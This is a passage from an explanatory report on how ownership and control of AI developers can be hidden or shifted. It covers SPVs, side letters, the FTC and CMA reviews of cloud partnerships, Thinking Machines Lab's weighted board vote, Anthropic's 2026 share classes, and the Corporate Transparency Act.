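OpenAI and Anthropic claim wider powers, since their restrictions also cover indirect transfers, but they may not be able to use those powers fully. Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) notes that contracts between an SPV and an authorised shareholder are nearly impossible for a company to police. Under Delaware law, a restriction imposed after someone has acquired shares binds that holder only if they accept it. Axios also expects Anthropic to do little to enforce its restrictions, because legal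 fights with small investors could delay its public offering.

Declaring a transfer void can make the ledger less informative. If Larkfield refuses to recognise a sale, the seller remains the registered holder and can still vote. The buyer may have paid in full and may have a private claim to the proceeds. The ledger is then legally correct, but the holder it lists can vote without having any money at stake.

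Companies may also have reasons not to investigate who holds their shares through SPVs. The law professor Anat Alon-Beck argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silicon Valley Faces a Reckoning Over Special Purpose Vehicles* (2026) that AI companies tolerated SPVs because they brought in money while keeping the number of holders of record low, and objected only as public offerings approached. The SEC's counting rules do discourage companies from investigating, because a company loses the benefit of the lower count once it knows that holders are using SPVs mainly to avoid registration. The timing of the warnings is consistent with her argument, but also with the simpler explanation that fraud and unauthorised sales grew as demand for the shares rose.

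### Are the people behind an SPV passive?

Tomales Bay's lawyer describes its investors as passive limited partners, who put in money and leave decisions to the manager. If SPV backers are generally passive, a regulator concerned with control might not need their names.

The description is usually accurate about votes. Leo had committed $50 million to the fund but could not prevent its own expulsion. Laster wrote of the fund that "all roads lead to Kahlon". An investor with so little say over the fund would have had even less over SpaceX.

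In 2021 Kahlon promised a potential Chinese investor quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits to the company and interviews with its chief financial officer, according to meeting minutes in the court records. The minutes do not show that any visit or interview took place. Tomales Bay's lawyer says that investors received only fund accounts with quarterly valuations, and no sensitive information about SpaceX.

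Access to a company's non-public information would matter most for a backer with interests in a competitor. David Su, co-founder of the Beijing venture capital firm MPCi, owned an entity that put $15 million into a SpaceX fund in 2020, and MPCi has backed Chinese competitors of SpaceX. ProPublica found no evidence that Su had done anything improper, and MPCi says he received no non-public information. An AI developer's investors might learn about unreleased models or computing plans even if they never cast a vote.

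Passive backers also leave their votes to someone else. At Larkfield, once the founder has sold one high-vote share, the founder has 90 votes and everyone else has 91, including the 20 held by North. If all the other shareholders oppose the founder, North's manager decides the outcome. The founder wins 110 to 71 if North votes in support and loses 91 to 90 if North votes against. The manager might have put in little or none of the money. If North's backers replaced the manager, or the manager sold the management business, someone new would control those 20 votes, but Larkfield's ledger would still list North as the holder.

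## Control by private contract: the FTC's study of AI partnerships and Thinking Machines Lab

An SPV hides the people behind a share, but a contract can give an investor influence that doesn't depend on shares, so even a complete list of the people behind every share would not reveal it. OpenAI and Anthropic signed contracts of this kind with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which have invested billions of dollars in the two developers and also sell them computing power. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain used legal powers to obtain documents about these deals. At Thinking Machines Lab, a younger AI developer, the terms of a founder's control became public because investor documents reached reporters.

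### What an investor can get by contract

A side letter is one way to give an investor special rights. A share purchase agreement or a commercial contract can do the same.

Suppose that a supplier owns no shares in Larkfield, the invented company, but lends it money and sells it computing power. Larkfield could give the supplier any of these rights:

- **Board seat:** on a board of five, the supplier's director casts a fifth of the votes.
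- **Board observer:** the supplier's representative attends meetings and reads the papers but cannot vote.
- **Veto:** Larkfield needs the supplier's consent for certain acts, such as new borrowing. The founder cannot overrule a refusal, even with 52.6% of the shareholder votes.
- **Consultation:** Larkfield must tell the supplier about a decision in advance or ask its opinion, which gives the supplier time to object.
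- **Information:** the supplier receives regular accounts, forecasts or customer figures.
- **Exclusivity:** Larkfield must buy its computing power only from the supplier, which can then slow a product by delivering late.

Shareholders can also promise one another how they will vote. Larkfield's founder lost a majority of the votes by selling one high-vote share. If the manager of North, the SPV, promised to vote North's shares as the founder wished, the founder would regain the majority, controlling 60.8% of the votes, without any change to the ledger.

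The best evidence on how common and how secret side letters are comes from private equity, an industry of funds that buy companies with investors' money. For *Side Letter Governance*, the law professors de Fontenay and Nili (2023) studied letters they had to collect by hand, from thirty years of buyout funds. They describe side letters as confidential and as a standard feature of the industry. The host of Wisconsin Law in Action's *Nili Side Letter Podcast* (2023) introduced side letters as "standard but difficult-to-study".

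Critics say side letters let fund managers favour some investors at the expense of smaller ones. Defenders compare the practice to charging customers different prices. *Side Letter Governance* finds fault with both views and recommends more standardised documents across investors and funds.

The study covers agreements between a fund and its own investors, like the letter Leo had from Kahlon's fund. It does not measure how often AI developers sign side letters with their shareholders. But venture capital funds commonly use side letters with their own backers, according to the law firm Cooley, so many of the investors who negotiate with AI developers know these agreements well.

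### What the FTC demanded

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer protection law. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet, Google's parent company. A year later its technology staff published their findings in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). The FTC reported that the three partnerships (Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic) had involved more than $20 billion of investment.

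The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require a company to answer specific questions in writing about its organisation, management and relations with other companies. The Commission can use this power without a specific law enforcement purpose, and the staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

The FTC demanded all the agreements behind each partnership, including term sheets, attachments and side letters. The companies also had to describe any governance or oversight rights, such as board seats, and list the dates and subjects of their regular meetings. The FTC also asked about one partner's influence over the other's product launches, prices and hiring. The companies had to produce documents on exclusivity and privileged access prepared for senior managers since January 2022, along with anything they had given other governments on these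 subjects. They supplied information until September 2024.

| Right or arrangement | What the FTC staff found | Partnerships |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The cloud provider's leaders could consult with or advise the developer | At least one |
| Advance notice | The provider heard of important decisions early | At least one |
| Parity | The developer could not release a model on its own service before launching it on the provider's cloud | At least one |
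| Limits on other deals | The developer faced restrictions on sharing benefits with other cloud providers or companies | More than one |
| Information | The contract required the exchange of financial and performance data | At least one |
| Staff exchange | Employees of one company could work inside the other | At least one |

Amazon and Google had together invested about $10.5 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. According to press reports cited by FTC staff, both held non-voting shares. If so, a table of voting power would have shown them with no votes, and their influence would have come from contracts and from Anthropic's need for money and computing power.

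Some of the rights directly affect how a developer runs its business. The parity clause, for example, affects when it can release a model. One cloud provider saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner. All three providers also build their own AI models, and one recorded that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it.

Spending commitments tie developers to their investors as well. According to press reports, Anthropic promised to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. Moving to another provider also takes time. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its published code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later. A developer that would struggle to switch providers has a reason to listen to its supplier, even if the supplier has no veto.

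The staff called the consultation and notice rights "a potential way" for providers to influence developers, and said that partners had exercised them to varying extents.

### What the FTC kept from the public

The FTC may publish information from such a study when that serves the public interest, but it must protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The staff therefore blacked out passages and removed names. For instance, they disclosed that one partnership gave the cloud provider input on something, but blacked out what it was. Readers cannot tell whether the company receiving weekly revenue figures was Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

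The Commission voted to release the report on January 17, 2025. In a *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025), Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported the decision only in part.

The evidence mostly supports the view that the FTC had to demand these contracts because no routine filing contained them. The staff wrote that public information had left gaps in their understanding, which motivated the study. As late as January 2025, more than five years after Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, they knew of no public disclosure of the nature of its ownership. OpenAI and Anthropic did not file public company reports then, Form D does not ask for investor agreements, and merger notices cover only certain large acquisitions.

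Microsoft, a public company, had told its shareholders about its $13 billion commitment to OpenAI, and both companies had announced that Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. But the companies chose which other terms to announce. Investors' contracts with Anthropic became public in 2026 with its share-offering document.

The FTC's study also went out of date quickly. On January 21, four days after the vote, Microsoft announced that it was giving up part of its exclusivity over OpenAI's computing and would instead have a right of first refusal to supply new capacity. The FTC had no standing requirement for the companies to report such changes, so to follow them it would have had to issue new orders or rely on company announcements.

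### How the UK judged Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the narrower question of whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. UK merger law recognises three levels of control. An investor has material influence if it can affect a company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy, and a controlling interest if it has outright voting control. Policy here includes the company's strategic direction and behaviour in the market.

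The CMA can review a deal that gives an investor any of these levels of control, or raises the investor to a higher one, if the deal also meets a test of UK turnover or market share. It began examining Microsoft and OpenAI on December 8, 2023. Three weeks earlier, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he had returned within days with Microsoft's support.

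The CMA's investigation of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI took 15 months. Its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) page dates the formal launch to March 4, 2025, one day before the decision. The CMA concluded in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 and did not have de facto control, so there was no new merger to review.

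Microsoft's formal governance rights would have been a poor guide to its influence. It was OpenAI's largest investor, but its 2023 agreement gave it mostly the usual protections for a financial investor and no right to appoint a director. The CMA found a high degree of influence elsewhere:

- **Funding:** Microsoft was in regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and used its position as the largest funder to influence commercial policy.
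- **Computing power:** Microsoft could use its control over supply to put pressure on OpenAI. This had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with some companies that used other clouds.
- **Intellectual property:** Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and the contract contained consent provisions. In early 2023 OpenAI asked Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead.

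OpenAI also showed signs of independence. It raised money from other investors, reached a deal with Apple and won looser terms on computing. Partly for this reason, the CMA found that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but not dictate it.

Under the 2019 and 2021 agreements, Microsoft could appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. It never did, so the list of directors would not have revealed that right. Reid Hoffman sat on both companies' boards for more than three years, but not through that right. Microsoft acquired the right to appoint a non-voting observer in December 2023 and gave it up the following July.

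The dispute over Altman's dismissal showed that Microsoft had influence that did not depend on a formal right, and a regulator could not have predicted the outcome even with every contract on file. Microsoft had less than an hour's notice before the dismissal became public. It then hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom were threatening to leave. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without this help, but it also gave weight to the staff petition and called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver".

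The CMA relied on formal information notices under section 109 of the Enterprise Act and on internal documents from both companies, and it needed both kinds of evidence. OpenAI first told the authority that Microsoft did not have even material influence, while Microsoft acknowledged that it did. The CMA also contrasted the companies' early account of how the consent provisions worked with "numerous instances" in their internal documents. The published decision omits the details of that account and of those instances because the CMA deleted commercially sensitive information at the companies' request. The deletions also cut off a sentence about Microsoft's rights after the words "enjoy a right".

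By 2025 the CMA had also run out of time to review the original deal. It generally has four months to refer a merger for an in-depth investigation, starting from the merger or from when it learns the material facts. More information in 2019 might not have led to a review. The CMA staff who look out for mergers thought then that the investment was not worth investigating, because OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent them a briefing note about its new agreement, and they again decided not to investigate, this time because Microsoft probably already had material influence over OpenAI.

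UK merger law therefore left a gap even though the regulator knew about the partnership. An investor with material influence can gain much more of it without reaching de facto control. Microsoft's investment grew from $1 billion to more than $13 billion without, in the CMA's view, giving Microsoft a higher level of control.

The CMA also opened investigations into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic in August 2024 and Google's in October. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that the CMA had closed both.

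### Mira Murati's board vote

Contracts can also concentrate power in a founder. Mira Murati, a former chief technology officer of OpenAI, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab and is its chief executive. In spring 2025 Palazzolo and Mascarenhas of The Information reported that the company was close to raising $2 billion at a $10 billion valuation, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The terms gave Murati one more board vote than all the other directors combined.

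The reporters learned this from documents shared with potential investors. The round had not closed, so the documents show the terms the company was offering, which may differ from those it finally signed. *Thinking Machines Lab*, a weaker source copied from Wikipedia, describes the weighted vote as in force.

If each of the *n* other directors has one vote, Murati has *n* + 1 of the 2*n* + 1 total votes, the minimum needed for a majority.

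| Other directors | Their combined votes | Murati's votes | Murati's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 60.0% |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 55.6% |
| 10 | 10 | 11 | 52.4% |

Under the reported formula, the other directors cannot outvote Murati, however many join the board. A fixed number of votes would offer less protection. If Murati had five votes against four other directors and the board added two more, the others could win six to five. The formula would raise Murati's votes to seven.

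Palazzolo, in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, describes the result as essentially a full veto over decisions such as accepting an acquisition offer or firing executives. The formula also lets Murati approve a proposal that every other director opposes, which is more power than a veto gives.

Fortune (2025) judged that this gave Murati more control than founders such as Mark Zuckerberg, who hold shares with extra votes. A founder with a majority of shareholder votes can usually elect the directors, but each director has one vote and may disagree. The founder may then have to replace directors to get a decision through, which Murati would not need to do. Fortune also noted that Murati might choose not to vote.

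Neither a share percentage nor Form D would reveal any of this, but the charter might. Delaware law allows a company to give one director more votes than another only through its charter. If Thinking Machines is a Delaware corporation and adopted the reported terms, they should be on public file. But the charter might attach the extra votes to a board seat without naming Murati, and a regulator would have to know to look for them.

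### What departures and new investors could change

The weighted vote lasts only as long as Murati stays on the board, so control also depends on who can remove a director. According to *Thinking Machines Lab*, the founding shareholders' votes count 100 times as much as ordinary votes. At that ratio, founders with 1% of the shares would have 50.3% of the votes.

Several founders have since left. Lightspeed, one of the company's investors, lists six co-founders on its *Thinking Machines* page: Murati, John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. In January 2026 OpenAI hired Zoph and Metz, along with Sam Schoenholz, an early researcher. Murati told staff that the company had terminated Zoph, according to Fortune (2026), and announced that Soumith Chintala would take over as technology chief. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup*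 (2026) reported that an OpenAI executive said the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks".

These departures would not have weakened Murati's position on the board. If a departing founder had been a director, Murati's votes and the other directors' combined votes would each have fallen by one, leaving the margin unchanged. With the reported voting power, Murati could have dismissed Zoph even if every other director had objected.

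Shareholder votes are another matter. Suppose that a company has 1,000 shares, that six founders own 50 each, and that founders' shares carry 100 votes. Two founders then leave:

- If the leavers keep their extra votes, they have 32.6% of the total between them, perhaps while working for a competitor.
- If their shares become ordinary ones, their combined voting power falls to 0.5%, and each remaining founder's rises from 16.3% to 24.0%.

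Either way, nobody has sold a share. The result depends on the conversion terms. Departing founders could also give a colleague their proxies.

A new funding round gives investors a chance to renegotiate. In September 2026 Thinking Machines was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from the chipmaker Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026). In November Nikita Statsenko (2026), writing for the Russian business site RB.RU, put the planned round at $5 billion and the valuation at $40 billion. Half of that round would buy Nvidia roughly 6% of the company.

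Under the weighted vote, an Nvidia director could not outvote Murati, even with the whole board's support. But Nvidia could ask for a veto or for changes to the formula, or gain influence through a chip supply contract, as Microsoft did through computing power. In June, Murati argued that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). If the 2025 terms still apply, the company's board cannot impose such a check without her agreement.

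## What Anthropic's 2026 share-offering document revealed

Murati's voting terms became public because reporters saw documents meant for investors, but Anthropic had to publish its founders' voting terms itself. Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a registration statement, Form S-1, describing its business, main owners and voting rules. Anthropic filed its S-1 publicly on October 26, 2026, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq in November. Comparing the filing with what outsiders had already worked out shows how much they could see while Anthropic was private.

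### What outsiders knew before the filing

In 2025, The New York Times obtained papers that Anthropic had submitted in a US competition case against Google. According to DatacenterDynamics, they showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own no more than 15%. Google had no votes, no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings. Such details were blacked out in the official court copies, and the commentator Siegler writes that the figures emerged because Anthropic's lawyers sent an unredacted version.

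Amazon did not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owned. In June 2026, estimates based on Amazon's public filings put the stake in the mid-to-high teens (Fortune, 2026). Amazon's quarterly report did describe the form of the investment. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter by capefearadvisors, Amazon had invested $8 billion through notes that were converting to non-voting preferred stock, and had an option to invest up to $5 billion more.

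Anthropic's charter, on file in Delaware, set out how shareholders chose the board. A contributor to the forum LessWrong, loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, combined it with company announcements to work out who held the seven seats on October 7:

- Common shareholders elected two directors, Dario and Daniela Amodei.
- Investors with voting preferred shares elected one, Yasmin Razavi.
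- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elected four. One of those seats was vacant.

Jay Kreps resigned from the board in May, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie, so for more than four months the trust's directors could not outvote the other three if he sided against them. An outsider could learn this only by reading the charter alongside Kreps's announcement of his resignation on LinkedIn.

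Several agreements behind the charter remained private, including the trust agreement, a voting agreement that bound the trust, and an investors' rights agreement. loops could only presume that the trust agreement let some large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust.

The public learned of the founders' plan for extra votes through leaks. In August, Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* relayed a report by The Information that the company was preparing a special class of stock. Reporters could not learn its terms. By September 25, the press was reporting that the founders would hold 50.1% of the votes. Anthropic was asking its shareholders to approve the change, according to The News International's *Anthropic IPO* (2026), which compares it to the founders' arrangement at the software company Palantir. Reuters then saw a copy of the filing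 and reported that a "Founder LLC" would hold the votes, in an article reposted as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

Outsiders had the main numbers roughly right before October 26. The filing projected that Google would own 13.7% after the offering and Amazon 14.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Because new shares would dilute Amazon's stake, 14.7% after the offering corresponds to about 16% before it, in line with the earlier estimates. But outsiders learned Google's figure through a court case, and the 50.1% figure from people who leaked the company's plans.

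### From confidential draft to completed offering

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1, almost five months before the public filing, that it had confidentially submitted a draft of the document to the SEC. That first draft may not have contained the founders' voting plan, which could still change as late as August.

After the public filing, Anthropic submitted *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 2 and a second amendment on November 10. The second gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share and a total of 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026).

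The offering closed on November 20. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, including about 24 million from existing shareholders. The company also sold $26 billion of non-voting shares privately to seven businesses: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. When FTX sold its stake in Anthropic, the buyers' names became public only through a bankruptcy case.

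The price and number of shares were both higher than in the November 10 amendment, so the projected stakes change slightly. If Amazon bought nothing further and Google spent exactly the $10 billion it had agreed to, Amazon held about 14.4% afterward and Google about 13.3%.

The SEC's review concerned disclosure and did not give the founders permission to take control. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that no regulatory body has approved or disapproved of the shares.

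### The five share classes

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
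| F | Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | None |

The Class T share has no part in general votes, which are votes on matters put to all stockholders, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. In *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) warns against adding the powers of Class T and Class F as if they were percentages of one vote. Together, the trust and Founder LLC can elect every director.

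The trust has five trustee seats, four of them filled in October. The trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. They influence the company mainly by choosing directors, since they do not manage it or set its strategy.

Founder LLC's first members are Anthropic's seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the Class F share. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A vote. The share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

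The Class F share has a fixed percentage of the votes instead of a fixed number. To hold 50.1% of the total, it must always carry about 1.004 times (50.1/49.9) as many votes as all the Class A shares combined. If Class A has 8.7 billion votes, Class F has slightly more, and if Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, Class F gains a little over a billion votes. At Larkfield, by contrast, new shares would dilute the founder's 100 votes.

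Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules because one holder or group has more than half of the general votes. Amazon and Google have large economic interests but no general votes, so whether New York's ownership disclosure rule would cover them depends on whether it is based on shares or votes.

### How control moved without a purchase

Each founder owned about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 2% of Anthropic. Together the seven had about 13% of the company. The Class F share gave them a majority of the general votes without their having to buy shares from anyone. Anthropic created the class by changing its charter and, according to the filing, would issue the share immediately before the offering closed.

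The founders can also vote their own Class A shares. If Amazon, Google and the company's charitable fund hold about a third of all shares in Class N, the founders' Class A shares would carry nearly 10% of the general votes. Voting together, the founders would have almost 60%.

Outside investors lost influence over the board. Preferred shareholders could previously elect one director. Under the new structure, Founder LLC can decide the election of every director whom the trust does not choose, which is three directors if the board still has seven seats.

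A private company could have made the same change with much less publicity. The amended charter would have been on file in Delaware, but it would not have had to name the founders, and the agreement among them could have stayed private.

Control can shift again inside Founder LLC. While the LLC has seven members, four of them must agree to direct the Class F share. If four members left, two of the remaining three could direct it. The share would still carry 50.1% of the votes, and Anthropic's stock ledger would list the same holder, Founder LLC. Anthropic must now report any change in control, but it is debatable whether a series of departures from the LLC would count as one.

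If one more founder left the LLC and only two remained for 90 days, the Class F share would disappear and Class A holders would have all the general votes. The trust would still elect most of the board.

### What would happen if Google sold its shares

A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so the buyer can cast general votes with it even though Google could not. Larkfield's high-vote shares, by contrast, lose votes when the founder sells them.

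If Google sold its entire stake to one unaffiliated buyer, Class A shares would rise from 66.6% to 80.3% of the company. The table uses the projected stakes of 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google, and Lichtenberg's figure of about 5% for Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which also holds Class N shares.

| Holder | Share of company | General votes before | General votes after | After, if Class F had ended |
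|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder LLC, through Class F | 0% | 50.1% | 50.1% | – |
| Google, then its buyer | 13.7% | 0% | 8.5% | 17.1% |
| A Class A investor | 5.0% | 3.7% | 3.1% | 6.2% |
| All other Class A holders | 61.6% | 46.2% | 38.3% | 76.7% |
| Amazon and the fund | 19.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The buyer's 8.5% is 13.7 divided by 80.3, multiplied by the 49.9% of votes that Class A holders share. The investor with 5% of the company loses about a sixth of their voting power without selling anything. Founder LLC loses none, because the Class F share gains votes to match the new Class A shares.

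The example assumes that no other shares change hands and that Amazon, Google and the fund hold all the Class N shares, but other companies bought about $16 billion of Class N in November. The fund's 846.8 million shares are closer to 6.5% of the shares outstanding, and come to about 5% only if the total includes shares that Anthropic may later issue to staff. Allowing for both points, the buyer would have 8.8% of the votes, and the other investor would fall from 3.9% to 3.2%.

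As long as the founders agree, neither the buyer nor the investor can change the result of a general vote. The conversion matters more if the founders are deadlocked, because the Class F share then follows the Class A vote, of which the buyer has 17.1%. The buyer would also have 17.1% of all general votes if Class F ended.

Google's stake was worth about $150 billion at the offering price, so a sale to several buyers is more plausible than a sale to one. A single buyer would have to report passing 5% of Class A to the SEC. If four unconnected buyers split the stake equally, each would hold about 4.3% of the class, and none would have to file. Investors could still see from Anthropic's regular accounts that the number of Class A shares had risen, but they might not learn who held the new votes.

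Amazon could also buy Google's shares in Anthropic. Under the wording on the S-1's cover, the shares would generally gain votes after such a sale, because Amazon is not affiliated with Google. A contract that limits Amazon's stake might prevent the purchase.

### The contracts among the exhibits

Anthropic attached 33 exhibits to the S-1, including contracts that had been private. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement, the founders' agreement and the investors' rights agreement among them. It also lists a stockholders' agreement, but nothing called a voting agreement.

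Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue. Such a condition gives Anthropic a reason to favour products that bring in money quickly, even though Google has no general voting rights. The revenue targets are blacked out, so readers cannot judge how demanding they are.

A separate agreement covered Google's $10 billion share purchase in November. If buying all the shares would have taken Google past an ownership threshold, it could buy fewer and provide the rest of the money as a note, a form of debt. Anthropic could therefore become more dependent on Google as a lender without any change in Google's percentage in the ownership table.

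Rijo also reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12%, which seems to conflict with the projected 14.7%. The two figures may use different totals. The 14.7% appears to be a share of the 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering. Bot Mutiny lists another 2.85 billion shares that Anthropic could issue to staff under options and stock awards. If those are included, Amazon's projected holding falls to about 12.1%, or about 11.9% after adjusting for the final size of the offering.

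That calculation makes it plausible that the cap includes shares not yet issued, but the cap might instead apply only to certain purchases or to one class of stock. A regulator comparing a contractual limit with a published stake would need to know how the contract counts shares.

Broadcom has influence as a creditor. It agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent for the chips it leases to Anthropic. The notes normally carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if issued during what the agreement calls a breach period. The interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash.

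Anthropic also depends on its investors to reach customers. Sales through cloud providers' marketplaces brought in about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. According to EconoTimes, the company described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

The exhibits name the parties, whereas the FTC staff's study of similar contracts mostly left names out. But an SEC rule lets a company omit terms that it treats as confidential and not material to investors. Anthropic withheld Google's revenue targets, the computing capacity that Amazon must deliver to unlock some of its funding, and the prices at which some debts can turn into shares. Without those prices, a reader cannot calculate how many shares the lenders might receive.

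Rijo reports that two exhibits are irrevocable proxies that let Dario Amodei vote shares belonging to two charities. A regulator who had only the stock ledger would attribute those votes to the charities.

Such proxies could become more important as the founders give away their shares. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their Anthropic equity, or about 1.3 billion shares in total. If every recipient signed a similar proxy, the founders would keep nearly 8% of the general votes through shares they no longer owned. The pledge does not require such proxies, and the two reported so far go only to Amodei.

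Employees can also lose votes, because Anthropic takes back the Class E shares of anyone who goes to work for a competitor. If many employees left for rivals, the remaining employees would hold a larger share of the Class E vote.

### The arguments over founder control

Anthropic defends the structure by arguing that its founders can protect the company's mission from pressure for quick profits. In a copy of the filing seen by Reuters, the company called them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Dario Amodei's stake of about 2% is among the smallest of any founder and chief executive to take a company public in recent decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. With only ordinary shares, the founders could have lost a vote to investors who wanted faster growth or less spending on safety.

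Founder control is common among technology companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class have trailed slightly. These figures do not establish that founder control caused the higher returns, since founders of the most sought-after companies can demand better terms. They also do not measure whether a company has kept to a public mission.

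The main objection is that a few people can make decisions that nobody else can overturn. Anthropic warned in the filing, Lichtenberg reports, that Class A investors' votes would generally make no difference. Investors who dislike a decision can sell their shares, but people affected by Anthropic's models have no such option. Popular AI points out that the founders' judgement on safety and access could shape those models for years.

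Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders will largely run the company as long as they keep the Class F share, and that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Mowshowitz also considers the trust better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

Market pressure is a stronger reason to give power to the trust than to the founders. Outside investors already couldn't choose most of the board before Class F existed. Class F does add protection in other votes, such as one on a merger, and could stop investors from changing the charter to weaken the trust. But if Mowshowitz is right, it also gives the founders most of what they need to weaken the trust themselves.

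The founders' pledge to give away most of their shares reduces their personal reason to put profit first, but it also means they would bear very little of the financial cost of a bad decision. After giving away 80%, the seven would together own less than 3% of the company and still control 50.1% of the general votes.

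## The Corporate Transparency Act and its narrowing, 2021 to 2026

Anthropic named the seven people behind Founder LLC because it was about to sell shares to the public. Most holding companies and investment vehicles never have to make such a disclosure, and the charters they file with a state do not name their owners. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021 to fill this gap. It required millions of companies to report their beneficial owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury.

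The reporting rules applied to American companies for less than fifteen months, and court orders suspended them for part of that time. In August 2026 the Treasury made its exemption of American companies permanent. OpenAI and Anthropic would not have had to report even under the original rules, but some of the vehicles and holding companies that own shares in AI developers would have.

### What companies had to report

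The law targeted anonymous shell companies, which have little or no business of their own and can hide whose money they hold. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) lists money laundering, terrorist financing and tax fraud among the crimes Congress wanted to combat. Congress passed the law over President Trump's veto.

FinCEN set out the details in *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirements* (2022), a rule that took effect on January 1, 2024. It covered corporations, limited liability companies and other entities created by filing a document with a state office, as well as foreign companies registered to do business in a state. It did not cover ordinary trusts, which need no such filing. Companies that already existed had a year to report, those formed in 2024 had 90 days, and those formed later had 30 days.

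A person could be a beneficial owner in either of two ways:

- **Ownership:** the person owned or controlled at least 25% of the company, directly or through other entities. For a company with shares, the rule used the person's share of the votes or of the value, whichever was greater.
- **Substantial control:** the person was a senior officer, could appoint or remove a senior officer or a majority of the board, or had substantial influence over important decisions. This influence could come from a contract or a financing arrangement.

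The founder of Larkfield, the invented company, owns 10% of its value but has 52.6% of the votes, so they meet the ownership test. A lender with a veto over Larkfield's main decisions might meet the control test without owning any shares.

A company reported each owner's name, date of birth, address and identity document number, with an image of the document. It did not have to report what percentage the person owned or why the person counted as an owner.

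If any of the reported information changed, the company had 30 days to file an update. If Larkfield's founder sold one high-vote share and fell from 52.6% of the votes to 49.7%, the founder would lose the majority but still pass the 25% test. The reported information would stay the same, so Larkfield would not have to file an update.

### Who could read the reports

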